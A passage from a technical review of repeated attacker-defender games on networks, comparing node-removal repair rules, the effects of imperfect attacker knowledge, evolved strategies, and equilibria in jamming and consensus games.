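| PRU | 4.1 | 1.5 | 6 | Small |
| Email | 9.6 | 0.5 | 5 | None |
| Blogs | 27.3 | 0.5 | 14 | None |
| Airports | 21.9 | 0.5 | 11 | None |

Balanced repair was best or tied for best on every network except the transit-stub graph. Kim and Anderson conclude that w = 0.5 is enough for networks with a density of at least 0.009, where density is the share of all possible edges that exist. Nine of the fifteen networks are at least that dense.

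The number of edges per new node is probably what matters, and a dense network gets enough of them even at half its original average. On the four sparse networks that escaped damage, balanced repair needed three or four edges per new node. On each of those four, the listed w is the point at which rounding gives new nodes one more edge. For the sparse random graph, for example, w = 0.7 gives two edges and w = 0.8 gives three. Most of the dense artificial networks also got three or four edges per new node at w = 0.5. The experiment tested no weight below 0.5, so the densest networks might have managed with less.

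A density threshold also does not carry over to networks of other sizes. A density of 0.009 means an average degree of about 5.4 in a network of 600 nodes, but 9,000 in a network of a million nodes.

Random repair was good enough on most of the dense networks once w reached 1. The exceptions were the blog and airport networks, where it did not fully withstand the betweenness attack even at w = 1.5. Preferential repair did especially badly against the degree attack on both the real and artificial networks.

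In a second set of runs, Kim and Anderson kept k_a at 10 and w at 1, varied k_d from 7 to 13, and measured the largest component after 50 rounds. It grew with k_d, most clearly on sparse networks, and balanced repair generally remained the best rule. Some of this growth occurs simply because a higher k_d leaves more nodes in the network. A network that starts with 600 nodes has 450 after 50 rounds at k_d = 7 and 750 at k_d = 13.

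### Why it helps to link quiet nodes

The number of edges changes in each round by roughly

k_d · m − k_a · (average degree of the targets).

With equal budgets, the network avoids a net loss of edges only if the attacked nodes have at most m edges each on average. Preferential repair keeps creating hubs, so every attack destroys more edges than the new nodes bring. Balanced repair connects new nodes to nodes that carry little traffic, which tends to even out the network and leaves no unusually valuable targets. It also gives peripheral nodes a second route, so losing one neighbour no longer disconnects them.

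Preferential repair can work if the defender can add more edges. In *Disaster Management in Scale-Free Networks* (2005), a new node joins at every step, and the attacker destroys a node with some probability, favouring well-connected ones. Each neighbour of the destroyed node then replaces its lost edge preferentially, and the destroyed node rejoins with m edges of its own. With m = 4, more than 97 percent of nodes stayed in one component even at an attack rate of 30 percent. This defender gets back every lost edge and m more, whereas the defender in Kim and Anderson's model gets only m for each new node. Kim and Anderson's attacker is also stronger, since it always targets the highest-ranked nodes and destroys as many as join.

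### The average-degree threshold

In all of Kim and Anderson's experiments, the largest component held up badly once the average degree fell below 2, whichever repair rule the defender used. Simple counting explains most of this. A component of s nodes needs at least s − 1 edges, and a graph with n nodes and average degree d has nd/2 edges in total. The share of nodes in the largest component, S, therefore obeys

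S ≤ d/2 + 1/n.

At an average degree of 1.5, no arrangement of the edges can connect more than about 75 percent of a large network's nodes. A connected graph with n nodes needs an average degree of at least 2 − 2/n, which is the average degree of a tree.

Random graphs do worse than this limit because some of their edges form loops instead of connecting separate parts of the network. Kim and Anderson generated 100 random graphs for each combination of size, from 300 to 1,500 nodes, and average degree, from 0 to 5. As the average degree fell, the largest component shrank slowly down to a degree of 2 and quickly below it, at every network size. In the standard theory of large random graphs, the largest component contains 94 percent of the nodes at an average degree of 3, 80 percent at 2, 58 percent at 1.5 and zero at 1. The decline is therefore gradual around 2, but below that value a defender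 can no longer keep the whole network connected.

The placement of edges matters even when the average degree stays above 2, because a network with a high average degree can still depend on a few nodes to connect its dense parts.

### The transit-stub exception

The transit-stub graph consists of clusters joined by a small number of gateway nodes, which a betweenness attack removes first. In Kim and Anderson's example, the first ten removals broke the graph into pieces. Balanced repair then linked new nodes to quiet nodes in different clusters, which made the new nodes gateways and the next targets. Against this attack, balanced repair did worse than both random and preferential repair.

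The same thing can happen on the seven-node graph. If the attacker removes X, every node in the two remaining triangles has a betweenness of zero. A new node that links B to E reconnects the triangles, but it is their only connection, just as X was. If each side has a budget of one node, the attacker can remove the new node in every round.

With a budget of two, the defender could build two connections, and one would survive the next removal. This probably explains why balanced repair became the best rule on the transit-stub graph when k_d was larger than k_a. Surviving gateways can accumulate until the clusters no longer depend on any one of them.

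Betweenness is also an imperfect guide to which nodes need more links. Bhagat-Conway, in *Supplemental materials for "Betweenness centrality is not a resilience metric"*, notes that betweenness counts only the shortest routes. A node on a slightly longer route can have zero betweenness and still be essential once the shortest route is gone.

### The risk of infiltration

Kim and Anderson point out that extra edges may help a disease spread but make an insurgent group more vulnerable to insiders, because each member can betray everyone they are in contact with. Their model leaves out this risk, and an infiltrator in it would be just another node.

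At the same w, an infiltrator who joins as a new node initially meets m members under any of the three rules, but the rules differ in which members those are. Preferential repair tends to introduce the infiltrator to the best-connected members. Balanced repair protects them but may introduce the infiltrator to members of several otherwise separate groups, which a cell structure is meant to prevent. Balanced repair's main advantage for a secretive network is that it can work with a small m. Members who fear both attack and betrayal would want the smallest m that keeps the network connected, but Kim and Anderson's results cover only connectivity, not the risk from betrayal.

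### Other ways to count costs

Kim and Anderson put a limit on edges, but other researchers have counted the costs of attack and repair differently. *Self-Repairing Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2004) had already treated edges as costly, in a model where the nodes affected by each loss create new ones. Domingo-Ferrer and González-Nicolás (2011), in *Decapitation of networks with and without weights and direction*, extended Nagaraja and Anderson's game to weighted networks and to directed ones, where a link may work in only one direction. They counted the cost of destroying and replacing nodes, and also treated longer average paths as a less obvious cost. Longer paths slow messages down, even if the network's largest component has not shrunk.

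According to Arnold and colleagues' summary of the study, the attacker always targeted betweenness, the defender used delegation or replenishment, and adding weights made almost no difference to the disruption. Kim and Anderson were not convinced by the cost functions and found their usefulness hard to evaluate.

Their own model has a similar gap on the attacker's side, because destroying a hub costs no more than destroying a node with one edge. Annibale, Coolen and Bianconi (2010), in *Network resilience against intelligent attacks constrained by degree dependent node removal cost*, gave the attacker limited resources and made the cost of removing a node depend on its degree. Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2017), in *Underestimated cost of targeted attacks on complex networks*, made the cost proportional to the number of edges removed. Under this cost, the leading methods for attacking nodes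 became very inefficient, and a method that removed selected edges instead outperformed all the others they tested.

The effect could be large in a repeated game. In Nagaraja and Anderson's network of 400 nodes, the ten biggest hubs have about 300 edges between them. An attacker limited by the number of edges, rather than nodes, could destroy about 55 average nodes instead of those ten hubs. Kim and Anderson's finding that degree and betweenness attacks are the most effective therefore depends on limiting the attacker by the number of nodes. A guarded server or a well-protected leader may be far harder to remove than an ordinary member.

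### Later tests of balanced repair

Arnold and colleagues compared the same three repair rules with a budget counted only in edges. Their networks had 100 nodes and 150 edges, the attacker removed three nodes per round, and each game lasted 20 rounds. The defender reconnected the lost nodes and spent any remaining edges mainly on nodes that had lost links. The table shows the average share of nodes outside the largest component once the attackers had adapted to each rule. In every case, the adapted attackers targeted nodes by betweenness.

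| Repair rule | 3 edges per round | 5 edges | 7 edges | 9 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Preferential | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Balanced | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Balanced repair performed best at every budget, and its advantage over random repair was greatest at seven edges. Preferential repair improved little even with three times as many edges.

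The sharp improvement between five and seven edges fits the average-degree threshold. If the attacker removes three nodes of average degree d, the network loses about 3d edges per round. Seven new edges can therefore sustain an average degree of about 2.3, but five only about 1.7. These figures are rough because the networks started at an average degree of 3 and the attacker did not choose nodes of average degree.

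These comparisons support Kim and Anderson, but each comes from a single run. The defender also used the same rule to build the network before the first attack, so part of balanced repair's lead may come from a better starting graph.

Alenazi, Cetinkaya and Sterbenz (2014) tested the idea of balance without replacing nodes. Their method adds links to an existing network within a budget, choosing those that make a centrality measure as equal as possible across nodes at the lowest cost. When they applied it to three realistic networks and simulated targeted attacks, the networks with balanced degrees held up better than those with balanced betweenness or closeness. If that also holds in a repeated game, a defender could get much of the benefit by linking new nodes to those with the fewest edges, without calculating betweenness for the whole network.

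## What each side knows, and what changes when strategies can adapt

Balanced repair requires the defender to know the betweenness of every node, but some repeated games give the defender much less information. In Cartledge and Nelson's game, the attacker, Mallory, has a map of the whole graph, while the defender knows only each node's neighbours and cannot tell where the next attack will come. Cartledge and Nelson do not specify how Mallory got the map.

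### How far each side can see

Cartledge and Nelson treat local and global knowledge as two ends of one scale. Someone who explores from a node to path length PL learns about everything within PL steps of it. This covers only the node's neighbours when PL = 1, and the whole graph when PL equals the diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two nodes. Alice, the defender, is limited to PL = 1, while Mallory, the attacker, can explore as far as his time and energy allow.

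For a random graph with average degree ⟨k⟩, they estimate the number of nodes that he discovers as

S = ⟨k⟩^PL.

At an average degree of 4, two steps reveal about 16 nodes and five steps about 1,024, which is more than Cartledge and Nelson's graphs contained. The formula overestimates in the later steps because many edges lead back to nodes Mallory already knows, but a few steps are enough to map most of a random graph. Cartledge and Nelson also cite an estimate that the Internet is at most 19 clicks across.

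For power-law and small-world graphs they give two values, 2·PL and the diameter, apparently as limits on S. The first fits a simple ring, where each step reveals one more node on either side. The second cannot be an upper limit, because a diameter is a distance, not a number of nodes. The true upper limit is the whole graph. In a star, for example, two steps from any outer node reveal every node, so hubs make a network easy to explore as well as easy to break.

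Alice has to choose at random which nodes will form new links. Cartledge and Nelson argue that she must activate enough of them to have a reasonable chance of covering the places Mallory has damaged, or the graph will inevitably become disconnected. If she activates 10 percent of the nodes, a given node with only one edge left has a 10 percent chance of being chosen. A damaged area of ten nodes has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one activated node. To raise that to 95 percent, she would have to activate about 26 percent of all nodes.

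Even with only local knowledge, Alice need not choose at random. A node that exchanges messages with its neighbours can notice when one disappears, so the nodes next to the damage could start the repair. The self-healing rule DASH works this way, but it handles one deletion at a time. Mallory makes 100 deletions before Alice's turn, so whole neighbourhoods may be gone by then.

Other games distribute knowledge differently. Cho and Gao (2016), in *Cyber War Game in Temporal Networks*, limit both sides to information from nodes within a set number of steps, because collecting a full map would use too much energy in a wireless network. In their game, attackers take over nodes instead of removing them, and defenders win nodes back, so nobody repairs the graph itself. Nystrom (2015), in *A Dynamic Game on Network Topology for Counterinsurgency Applications*, reverses Cartledge and Nelson's asymmetry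 by giving the attacker a partial map and the defender a complete one.

| Game | What the attacker sees | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cartledge and Nelson | Whole graph | Each node's neighbours |
| Nagaraja and Anderson | Whole graph | Local information |
| Kim and Anderson | Whole graph | Whole graph under balanced repair, but not what has disappeared |
| Arnold and colleagues | Whole graph | Whole graph |
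| Cho and Gao | A few steps around each attacker | A few steps around each defender |
| Nystrom | A part that grows during play | Whole graph |

### When the attacker's map contains errors

A real attacker's map of the network would have mistakes. In *Impact of imperfect information on network attack*, Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues (2015) measured how much such mistakes matter when nobody repairs the network. They built random and power-law graphs with 2,500 nodes and an average degree of 4, and gave the attacker a faulty copy of each. The copy omits a fraction δ of the true edges and adds false edges equal to a fraction α of the number of true ones. With both at 0.25, the map of a graph with 5,000 edges lacks 1,250 of them and shows 1,250 that do not exist.

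The attacker ranks nodes on the faulty map, removes the top one from both the map and the real graph, and ranks the rest again. Melchionna and colleagues tried ranking by degree, by betweenness and by "dynamical importance", which is the relative fall in the adjacency matrix's largest eigenvalue caused by removing a node. Dynamical importance takes much less computation than betweenness. They averaged their results over 50 graphs of each kind.

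On random graphs with both kinds of error at 25 percent, betweenness lost its slight lead over dynamical importance, perhaps because every edge in the graph can affect it. Both attacks remained clearly better than the degree attack, so an attacker with a moderately bad map should still use it to look for central nodes.

Missing edges harmed the attacker much more than the same number of false ones. This is probably because a map with missing edges falls apart before the real network does, and after that the attacker cannot see which nodes hold the real network together. Melchionna and colleagues suggest that anyone who infers a network without hubs from noisy data should include doubtful edges, even if some are false.

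Power-law graphs were far less sensitive to errors. Even when the map lacked 75 percent of the true edges and contained as many false edges as the real graph had edges, the attacker needed hardly any extra removals to halve the largest component. The errors had a significant effect only after that point. A hub with 400 edges still shows about 100 if three quarters of them are missing, and false edges placed at random add only about four to each node, so the hubs still have the most edges on the map.

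In a repeated game, the attacker's map also goes out of date. Kim and Anderson's sparse power-law network has about 1,200 edges, and balanced repair adds about 40 per round. If the total stays roughly constant, an attacker who never scouted again would be missing a quarter of the edges after seven or eight rounds. Missing edges are the more harmful kind of error, and the attacker would also not know that the new nodes at their ends exist.

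### Hiding the network on purpose

Melchionna and colleagues placed their errors at random, but a defender could choose them. Suppose the attacker's map of the seven-node graph (two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F, joined through X) has one false edge. With an accurate map, the attacker would remove X and split the graph. If the false edge joins B to E, those two nodes have the highest betweenness on the map, so the attacker removes one of them and the real graph stays connected. Of the 13 possible false edges, only the four that join B or C to E or F protect the graph this way. A random false edge would therefore work less than a third of the time, while a defender who understood the graph could always pick one that works.

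Domingo-Ferrer and González-Nicolás concluded from their simulations that hiding the topology is important. According to Nystrom, they showed the attacker a sub-network of limited size and allowed attacks only within it. The attackers with the least information did far worse than those who saw more or all of the network. However, nodes outside the sub-network were safe no matter how important they were, so the setup limited the attacker's reach as well as its knowledge. The result does not separate the effects of these two limits. Nystrom objects that an attacker's information changes during a real conflict.

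Secrecy can also hurt the defender. If members hide their links from each other so that the attacker can't discover those links, nobody has the map of the network needed for balanced repair.

### An attacker who gathers intelligence

Nystrom's own simulation lets the attacker learn during the game. It uses two 100-node networks whose degree distributions roughly match those of two real groups of 19 people: the hijackers of 11 September 2001 and the bombers of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998. The hijacker network is sparse, with no node above degree 5. The embassy network has more edges, and some nodes have degrees as high as 9.

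The attacker starts out knowing a random selection of the nodes and all the edges among them. In each turn, if the largest component on the known map has reached a set share of the network, the attacker removes the known node that ranks highest on a chosen measure and has some chance of discovering each of its neighbours. Otherwise, the attacker spends the turn investigating several of the ten highest-ranked known nodes, again with some chance of discovering their neighbours.

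The defender calculates a "utility" for each member:

u(i) = Σⱼ δ^d(i,j) − κ · (degree of i).

Here d(i,j) is the distance between members i and j, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Members gain utility from being close to others and lose κ for each direct link. If anyone's utility falls below a threshold, the defender spreads that member's links over a ring or clique. Otherwise the defender recruits a new node. The game ends after 500 rounds, when only a handful of nodes are left, or when the members' average utility falls below a quarter of its starting value. The score is the size of the largest component at the end.

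Nystrom, Robbins and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating attacker and defender strategies within a dynamic game on network topology*, report that the attacker's initial information had a significant effect only on "a topology conducive to defense", which in the 2015 thesis is the embassy network. Nystrom's explanation is that the embassy network has critical nodes that a well-informed attacker can pick out, while the sparse hijacker network has none, so an attacker has to wear it down slowly regardless of what they know.

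The thesis's figures do not support such a simple account. The overall effect of information on the embassy network narrowly misses the usual 5 percent significance threshold (p = 0.0506), and its direction is the opposite of the expected one. Attackers who started out knowing 90 percent of the nodes left a largest component about 13 nodes bigger, on average, than those who started out knowing 10 percent. The effect also depends on how recruits choose their links. The table shows the largest-component sizes that Nystrom's estimates predict with the other factors at their middle settings.

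| How recruits link | Attacker starts with 10% of nodes | Attacker starts with 90% of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly near their first contact, favouring high degree | 81 | 115 |
| Mostly at random | 94 | 88 |

Extra information helped the attacker slightly when recruits linked at random, but hurt the attacker badly when they did not. The stopping rule may partly explain this. An attacker who quickly drives down the members' utility ends the game while many nodes are still connected, and the score counts this success as a good result for the defender.

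Nystrom advises defenders to recruit preferentially against a poorly informed attacker and at random against a well-informed one. The estimates in the table support the opposite choice in both cases, and they also contradict the advice on recruiting when links are cheap or expensive. The advice and the estimates would agree if a high value of the recruitment parameter meant mostly preferential links, but the thesis defines the parameter as the share of random links. The experiment gives some evidence that information and repair interact, but this inconsistency makes it an unreliable guide to which repair rule to use.

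It also seems to conflict with Melchionna and colleagues' finding that errors matter least on networks with hubs, but their attacker knows every node and is wrong only about edges. Nystrom's attacker may not know that a node exists, and one who starts with a random 10 percent of the nodes has a 90 percent chance of missing any particular hub. Also, a node of degree 9 is a small hub compared with those in a power-law graph of 2,500 nodes.

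The choice of target had a clearer effect than the amount of information. On both networks, degree, closeness and "proximal target betweenness", a variant that counts a node only when it is next to one end of a path, did better than ordinary betweenness and the clustering coefficient. The two groups of measures differed by about 26 nodes on the hijacker network and 20 on the embassy network. Whether the defender used rings or cliques made no significant difference, whereas Nagaraja and Anderson found a large gap.

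This is one of the few repeated games in which betweenness did badly. Nystrom attributes this to betweenness requiring knowledge of the whole network, but the clustering coefficient also did badly, and it depends only on the links among a node's neighbours. If incomplete knowledge were the cause, betweenness should also have improved as the attacker's starting map grew, but the final statistical models include no such effect. Melchionna and colleagues also found that betweenness beat degree even on a poor map of a random graph, which counts against Nystrom's explanation.

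Nystrom also varied the attacker's patience in single games on the embassy network. An attacker who waited to learn nearly everything before striking gave the defender time to recruit, and the network grew well beyond its original 100 nodes. More aggressive attackers did better. Gathering intelligence used up a turn but had no other penalty, so the simulation cannot show how much intelligence is worth gathering.

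### Letting the strategies evolve

In all these games, a player's method of choosing targets or links stays the same, even if the player's information changes. Arnold and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to let the methods change. They started with 200 attackers and 200 defenders and ran it for 500 generations. Both sides could see the whole graph.

Each attacker has three weights between 0 and 100, one each for targeting by degree, by betweenness and at random. Each defender has three weights for preferential, balanced and random repair. To choose a target, the attacker gives node i the score

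s(i) = G₁N₁(i) + G₂N₂(i) + G₃N₃(i),

where the G's are the weights and the N's are the node's values on the three measures, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The chance of removing node i is s(i) divided by the sum of all the scores. Even an attacker who cares only about betweenness therefore does not always hit the top target. On the seven-node graph, this attacker would remove X 36 percent of the time, and A or D 32 percent of the time each. Defenders choose the far ends of new edges in the same way.

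In each generation, attackers and defenders meet in random pairs. The defender builds the 100-node network, and the two sides then play 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker removes three nodes and the defender adds five edges. The defender's fitness is the average share of nodes in the largest component, and the attacker's fitness is 1 minus that share. Fitter players are more likely to pass on their weights, each of which has a 5 percent chance of a small random change.

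Arnold and colleagues first let one side evolve against a fixed opponent. Attackers quickly settled on betweenness attacks against all three repair rules. Defenders settled on balanced repair against all three attacks, but sometimes much more slowly. Against random attacks, they needed about 400 generations to get near the best possible result, because even a modest weight on random repair lowered their fitness.

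When both sides evolved together, the attackers adapted first by targeting nodes with high betweenness, and the defenders' fitness fell. After about 50 generations, the defenders began to switch to balanced repair and their fitness recovered. Neither side changed much after that. The table shows how the average share of nodes in the largest component changed at four defender budgets.

| Edges added per round | First generation | Last generation |
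|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Evolution helped the attackers more than the defenders at three or five edges, but it helped the defenders more at seven or nine, where no attacker could do much.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy matters most when the defender has slightly more resources than the attacker. The results against adapted attackers fit this for the defender's choice, since balanced repair's lead over random repair was largest at seven edges per round. But the attacker's choice mattered more when the defender had fewer resources. Against defenders who had adapted to each attack, the largest component held 92 percent of the nodes under random attack and 63 percent under betweenness attack at five edges per round, compared with 97 and 95 percent at seven.

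"Slightly more resources" is imprecise, because the attacker's budget is measured in nodes and the defender's in edges. Three nodes of average degree have nine edges in the starting network, so a defender with five or seven edges does not obviously have more resources. A more precise reading is that strategy matters most when good repair can barely keep the network together and poor repair cannot.

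The experiment has other limits. Apart from the 25 co-evolution runs, which varied very little, each scenario rests on a single run. Arnold and colleagues measured the size of the largest component but not how quickly messages could cross it. The players adapt only from one generation to the next. Their weights stay fixed for all 20 rounds of a game, so an attacker cannot respond to how the defender repairs the network. An attacker who saw new nodes repeatedly joining quiet areas might target the places where the next links were likely to go, but a mixture of degree, betweenness and chance cannot express that strategy.

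The experiment also assumes that both sides have complete knowledge of the network, so it does not show whether balanced repair would still win if the defender had to estimate betweenness from a partial map.

### Learned players in related games

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, could produce players that respond during a game. Recent studies of learned network defence are mostly about protecting computers from intrusion, where the defender cannot rebuild the graph's links. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, the attacker starts with control of one machine and must scan to find others. The defender also has an incomplete view, and both sides act at the same time. The score is the number of machines the attacker controls, so the defender can lose even if the network stays connected.

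*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game closer to the removal game. A node leaves a network of 8 to 25 nodes, though not because of an attack, and the defender responds by placing decoys on edges instead of adding new edges. The attacker then chooses a path from an entry point to a valuable target. Sayed and colleagues scored each decoy placement by how much more the defender loses than with the best possible placement, when the attacker responds optimally.

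| Method of placing decoys | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Exact solver | 9 |
| Best fine-tuned language model | 217 |
| Uniformly at random | 480 |
| Best language model without fine-tuning | 511 |
| On the most central edges | 636 |

Five of the six models fine-tuned on the solver's solutions beat random placement. None of the ten models without this training did, though the test used small or low-cost models, not the strongest available. The centrality-based rule came last because it is predictable, and an attacker who knows it can go around the decoys.

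Balanced repair could in principle be exploited in the same way. It strongly favours nodes with zero betweenness, so an attacker who knows the rule can predict much of the next repair. None of the fixed or evolved attackers in the repeated games could use such a prediction.

A player who learns still has this weakness if the opponent understands how they learn. Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, set a defender trained by reinforcement learning against an attacker who knew the learning method. The attacker could exploit that knowledge to significantly outperform a naive defender. Nodes are not removed or repaired in this game, but a defender who adjusted a repair rule after every attack would face the same danger.

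## Equilibria: attack and recovery when both sides plan ahead

The players in most of the games so far follow a rule, and even the evolved players keep the same weights throughout a game. An equilibrium analysis assumes more capable players, who know each other's options, costs and aims, work out how the other side will reply to each possible move, and choose their own moves accordingly.

### Working backwards from the last move

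When the attacker moves first and the defender replies, the standard way to find an equilibrium is backward induction, which solves the last move first. In symbols, if a is an attack, d a repair, and U_A and U_D the two payoffs, the steps are:

1. For each possible attack a, find the repair d*(a) that makes U_D(a, d) as large as possible.
2. Find the attack that makes U_A(a, d*(a)) as large as possible.

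Nugraha (2022), in *Consensus and Clustering of Dynamic Resilient Multiagent Systems under Repeated Games*, gives a small example. If the attacker does nothing, both sides get 0. If it attacks, the attacker gets 2 and the defender gets −2 without repair, or 1 and −1 with repair. After an attack, the defender prefers to repair and get −1 rather than −2. The attacker expects this and attacks, because it gets 1 rather than the 0 it would get from doing nothing.

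Now suppose that attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by 1.5. An attack followed by repair then gives the attacker −0.5, so the attacker does better not to attack. The defender's readiness to repair deters the attack, so no repair is needed.

This deterrence works only if the defender would actually repair. If repairing also costs 1.5, a defender who repairs ends up with −2.5, which is worse than the −2 from leaving the damage alone. The defender could still promise to repair, and an attacker who believed the promise would stay away. Neither side could then gain by changing its plan alone, so this is an equilibrium, but it rests on an empty threat. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because each side's plan must also be its best from every later point in the game, including just after an attack. Backward induction finds the plans that meet this requirement, and here it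 predicts an attack and no repair.

### The jamming game

In the jamming game of Nugraha and colleagues, the attacker blocks edges with interference, and the defender recovers some of them by having the nodes at their ends transmit more strongly. Both sides know the whole graph and each other's costs and energy.

Each round begins with the full graph. After a fixed wait, the attacker jams m_A edges for a time T_A. The defender responds after a time g and recovers m_D of the jammed edges for a time T_D. The round ends when the jamming stops and all the edges work again. Each side chooses a number of edges and a duration, and the defender chooses after seeing the attack.

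The payoffs depend on a connectivity score C. If the graph is connected, C is its edge connectivity λ. If it is disconnected, C is minus the number of edges needed to reconnect it, which is one less than the number of components. A graph in three components scores −2. With C₁ as the score under jamming and C₂ as the score after recovery, the payoffs are

U_A = −C₁(T_A − T_D) − C₂T_D − β_A m_A T_A

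U_D = C₁(T_A − T_D) + C₂T_D − β_D m_D T_D,

where β_A and β_D are the costs of blocking and recovering one edge for one unit of time.

Nugraha and colleagues' example graph has four nodes and five edges, so only one pair of nodes is not linked. The table shows the graph's score when the attacker chooses the best edges to block. It also shows what the attacker gains per unit of time before any recovery if β_A is 0.4, as in their simulations.

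| Edges blocked | Score | Attacker's earnings per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −3 | 1.0 |

An attack that leaves the graph connected always leaves the attacker worse off, so any attack the attacker chooses will disconnect it. Splitting a connected graph into c components requires blocking at least c − 1 edges and gains the attacker c − 1 per unit of time before costs. Attacking therefore cannot benefit the attacker if β_A is above 1. The defender's limit is 2, because recovering one edge can raise the score by at most 2, from −1 to 1. Nugraha and colleagues prove both limits.

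Energy limits how long the players can keep going. Each starts with a store B, which recharges at a rate ρ, and the total spent by time t may not exceed B + ρt. A player who starts at time s and works on m edges can continue for at most

(B + ρs − energy already spent) / (βm − ρ).

Blocking more edges does more damage but shortens the attack.

Backward induction leaves four possible forms of equilibrium:

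- The attacker does nothing, because attacking costs too much.
- The attacker jams until the energy runs out, and the defender does not respond, because recovery costs too much.
- The attacker jams only until the defender is ready to respond, then stops.
- The attacker jams until the energy runs out, and the defender recovers edges for as long as possible.

### Two nodes and one edge

The smallest case, a graph with two nodes joined by one edge, shows what determines which of the last two forms occurs. Here C is −1 when the edge is blocked and 1 when it works. Suppose β_A is below 1 and β_D is below 2, so both sides are willing to act. Let T be the longest time the attacker can jam the edge, and R the time for which the defender can recover it during such an attack.

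If the attacker stops as soon as the defender is ready, the jamming lasts for time g and earns

(1 − β_A)g.

If the attacker continues to the end, each unit of time brings 1 − β_A while the edge is down, and −1 − β_A while it is recovered. The total is

(1 − β_A)T − 2R.

The long attack is at least as good if

β_A ≤ 1 − 2R/(T − g).

The right-hand side is positive only if R is less than half of T − g. So a long attack is worthwhile only if the defender will run out of energy before half of the remaining time has passed, however few resources jamming takes.

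For example, let β_A = 0.2, T = 10 and g = 1. The short attack earns 0.8. If the defender can recover the edge for 3 units of time, the long attack earns 8 − 6 = 2, so the attacker continues. If the defender can recover it for 4 units, the long attack earns nothing and the attacker stops after one unit. The defender then never recovers anything and would appear idle in a record of the game, even though its spare energy cut the attack from ten units of time to one.

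In larger graphs, the number of edges adds to this effect. Nugraha and colleagues compared a path of four nodes with four fully linked nodes. To disconnect the fully linked graph, the attacker must attack more edges, which uses more energy, so it could not outlast the defender. It made only short attacks on that graph.

### Agents that try to agree

The nodes in these games are agents trying to reach consensus, meaning agreement on a common number, such as a speed or a direction. Agent i holds a number xᵢ and keeps moving it towards those of its neighbours at the rate

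dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the agents it can currently hear. If the graph stays connected, all the numbers converge. The time until they are close together gives another measure of damage.

In the four-node example, agreement took about 1.04 units of time without jamming and 1.54 against an attacker with little energy. By the energy formula, that attacker could block all five edges for about 0.31 units in the first round, while the defender needed 0.3 units to respond, which is why the defender recovered nothing. Agreement took about 4 units against an attacker with ten times the starting energy and a faster recharge.

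The attacker cannot prevent agreement in this version, because blocking even one edge uses energy faster than the attacker regains it. The full graph keeps coming back, and each time the agents move closer to agreement. Nugraha and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the time to agreement, but it is very loose, at more than 500 time units for the stronger attacker.

A later version of the game allows the graph to be divided permanently. *Cluster Formation in Multiagent Consensus via Dynamic Resilient Graph Games*, by Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, adds a stronger kind of jamming that the defender cannot overcome. It uses s times as much energy per edge as the ordinary kind, with s = 2 in the paper's examples. The attacker's energy may also recharge fast enough to keep some edges blocked forever.

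The payoffs changed as well. The game is now zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and the attacker is rewarded for keeping apart agents whose numbers differ. The number of components gives way to a measure of their sizes,

c = Σ (component size)² − n²,

which is minus the number of ordered pairs of agents that cannot reach each other. Splitting twelve agents into groups of 10, 1 and 1 gives −42, while splitting them into two groups of six gives −72. The attacker prefers the even split, although it produces fewer components.

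Nugraha and colleagues show that the attacker can keep the agents from agreeing only if

⌊ρ_A/β_A⌋ ≥ sλ,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The left side is the number of edges that the attacker can afford to block at ordinary strength without ever stopping. The condition is necessary because the defender keeps coming back to recover edges under ordinary jamming. To divide the agents for good, the attacker has to block a whole cut, at least λ edges, with the strong signal.

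Meeting the condition does not guarantee division, because the attacker may prefer to save energy. Each game now has two parts, and the players plan both at the start. In one worked case, three agents stand in a line and hold the numbers x, 0 and −x. In the first part the attacker blocks one edge, either strongly or at ordinary strength. Ordinary jamming achieves nothing at first, because the defender recovers the edge at once, but it saves enough energy for the second attack to last 3 units of time instead of 1. The payoffs are about

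- 9.03x² + 8 for strong jamming in the first part
- 2.65x² + 16 for ordinary jamming.

Strong jamming is better if x is above 1.12. When the agents are already close to agreement, the attacker gains less by keeping them apart, so it waits and they move even closer.

A faster recharge for the attacker can help the agents. In a second case with three agents and recharge rates between 2 and 3, the attacker opens with strong jamming at rates below about 2.81 and with ordinary jamming above that. In a simulation with five agents, an attacker with a recharge rate of 2.5 met the condition for preventing agreement, but the agents agreed anyway. At a rate of 5, the agents stayed divided.

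This attacker's payoff covers only the two parts of the current game, so an attack can be the best choice over that period and still allow the agents to reach agreement later. In the later chapters of the thesis, players plan several steps ahead and revise their plans. Nugraha reports that the player with the better planning horizon does better over time.

### Build, attack, recover

The jamming games take the graph as given. In the three-stage game of Chen and colleagues, the defender also decides what to build. The game runs from time 0 to time 1:

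1. At time 0 the defender builds a network on n nodes, paying c_D per edge.
2. At time τ the attacker removes edges, paying c_A for each.
3. After a further delay τ_R the defender can add edges, again at c_D each.

The defender's payoff is the share of time the network is connected, minus the cost of all the edges built. The attacker's payoff is the share of time the network is disconnected, minus the cost of the attack. An earlier version, *A Dynamic Game Analysis and Design of Infrastructure Network Protection and Recovery* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2017), writes the solution as three nested problems. The best recovery depends on the original network and the attack, the best attack takes that recovery into account, and the best original network takes both into account.

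The simplest case is a defender who will always rebuild. This happens if the time left after the delay is worth more than a whole new tree, or 1 − τ − τ_R > (n − 1)c_D. The attacker can then gain at most τ_R, the time before recovery, so it is worth removing at most

k = ⌊τ_R/c_A⌋

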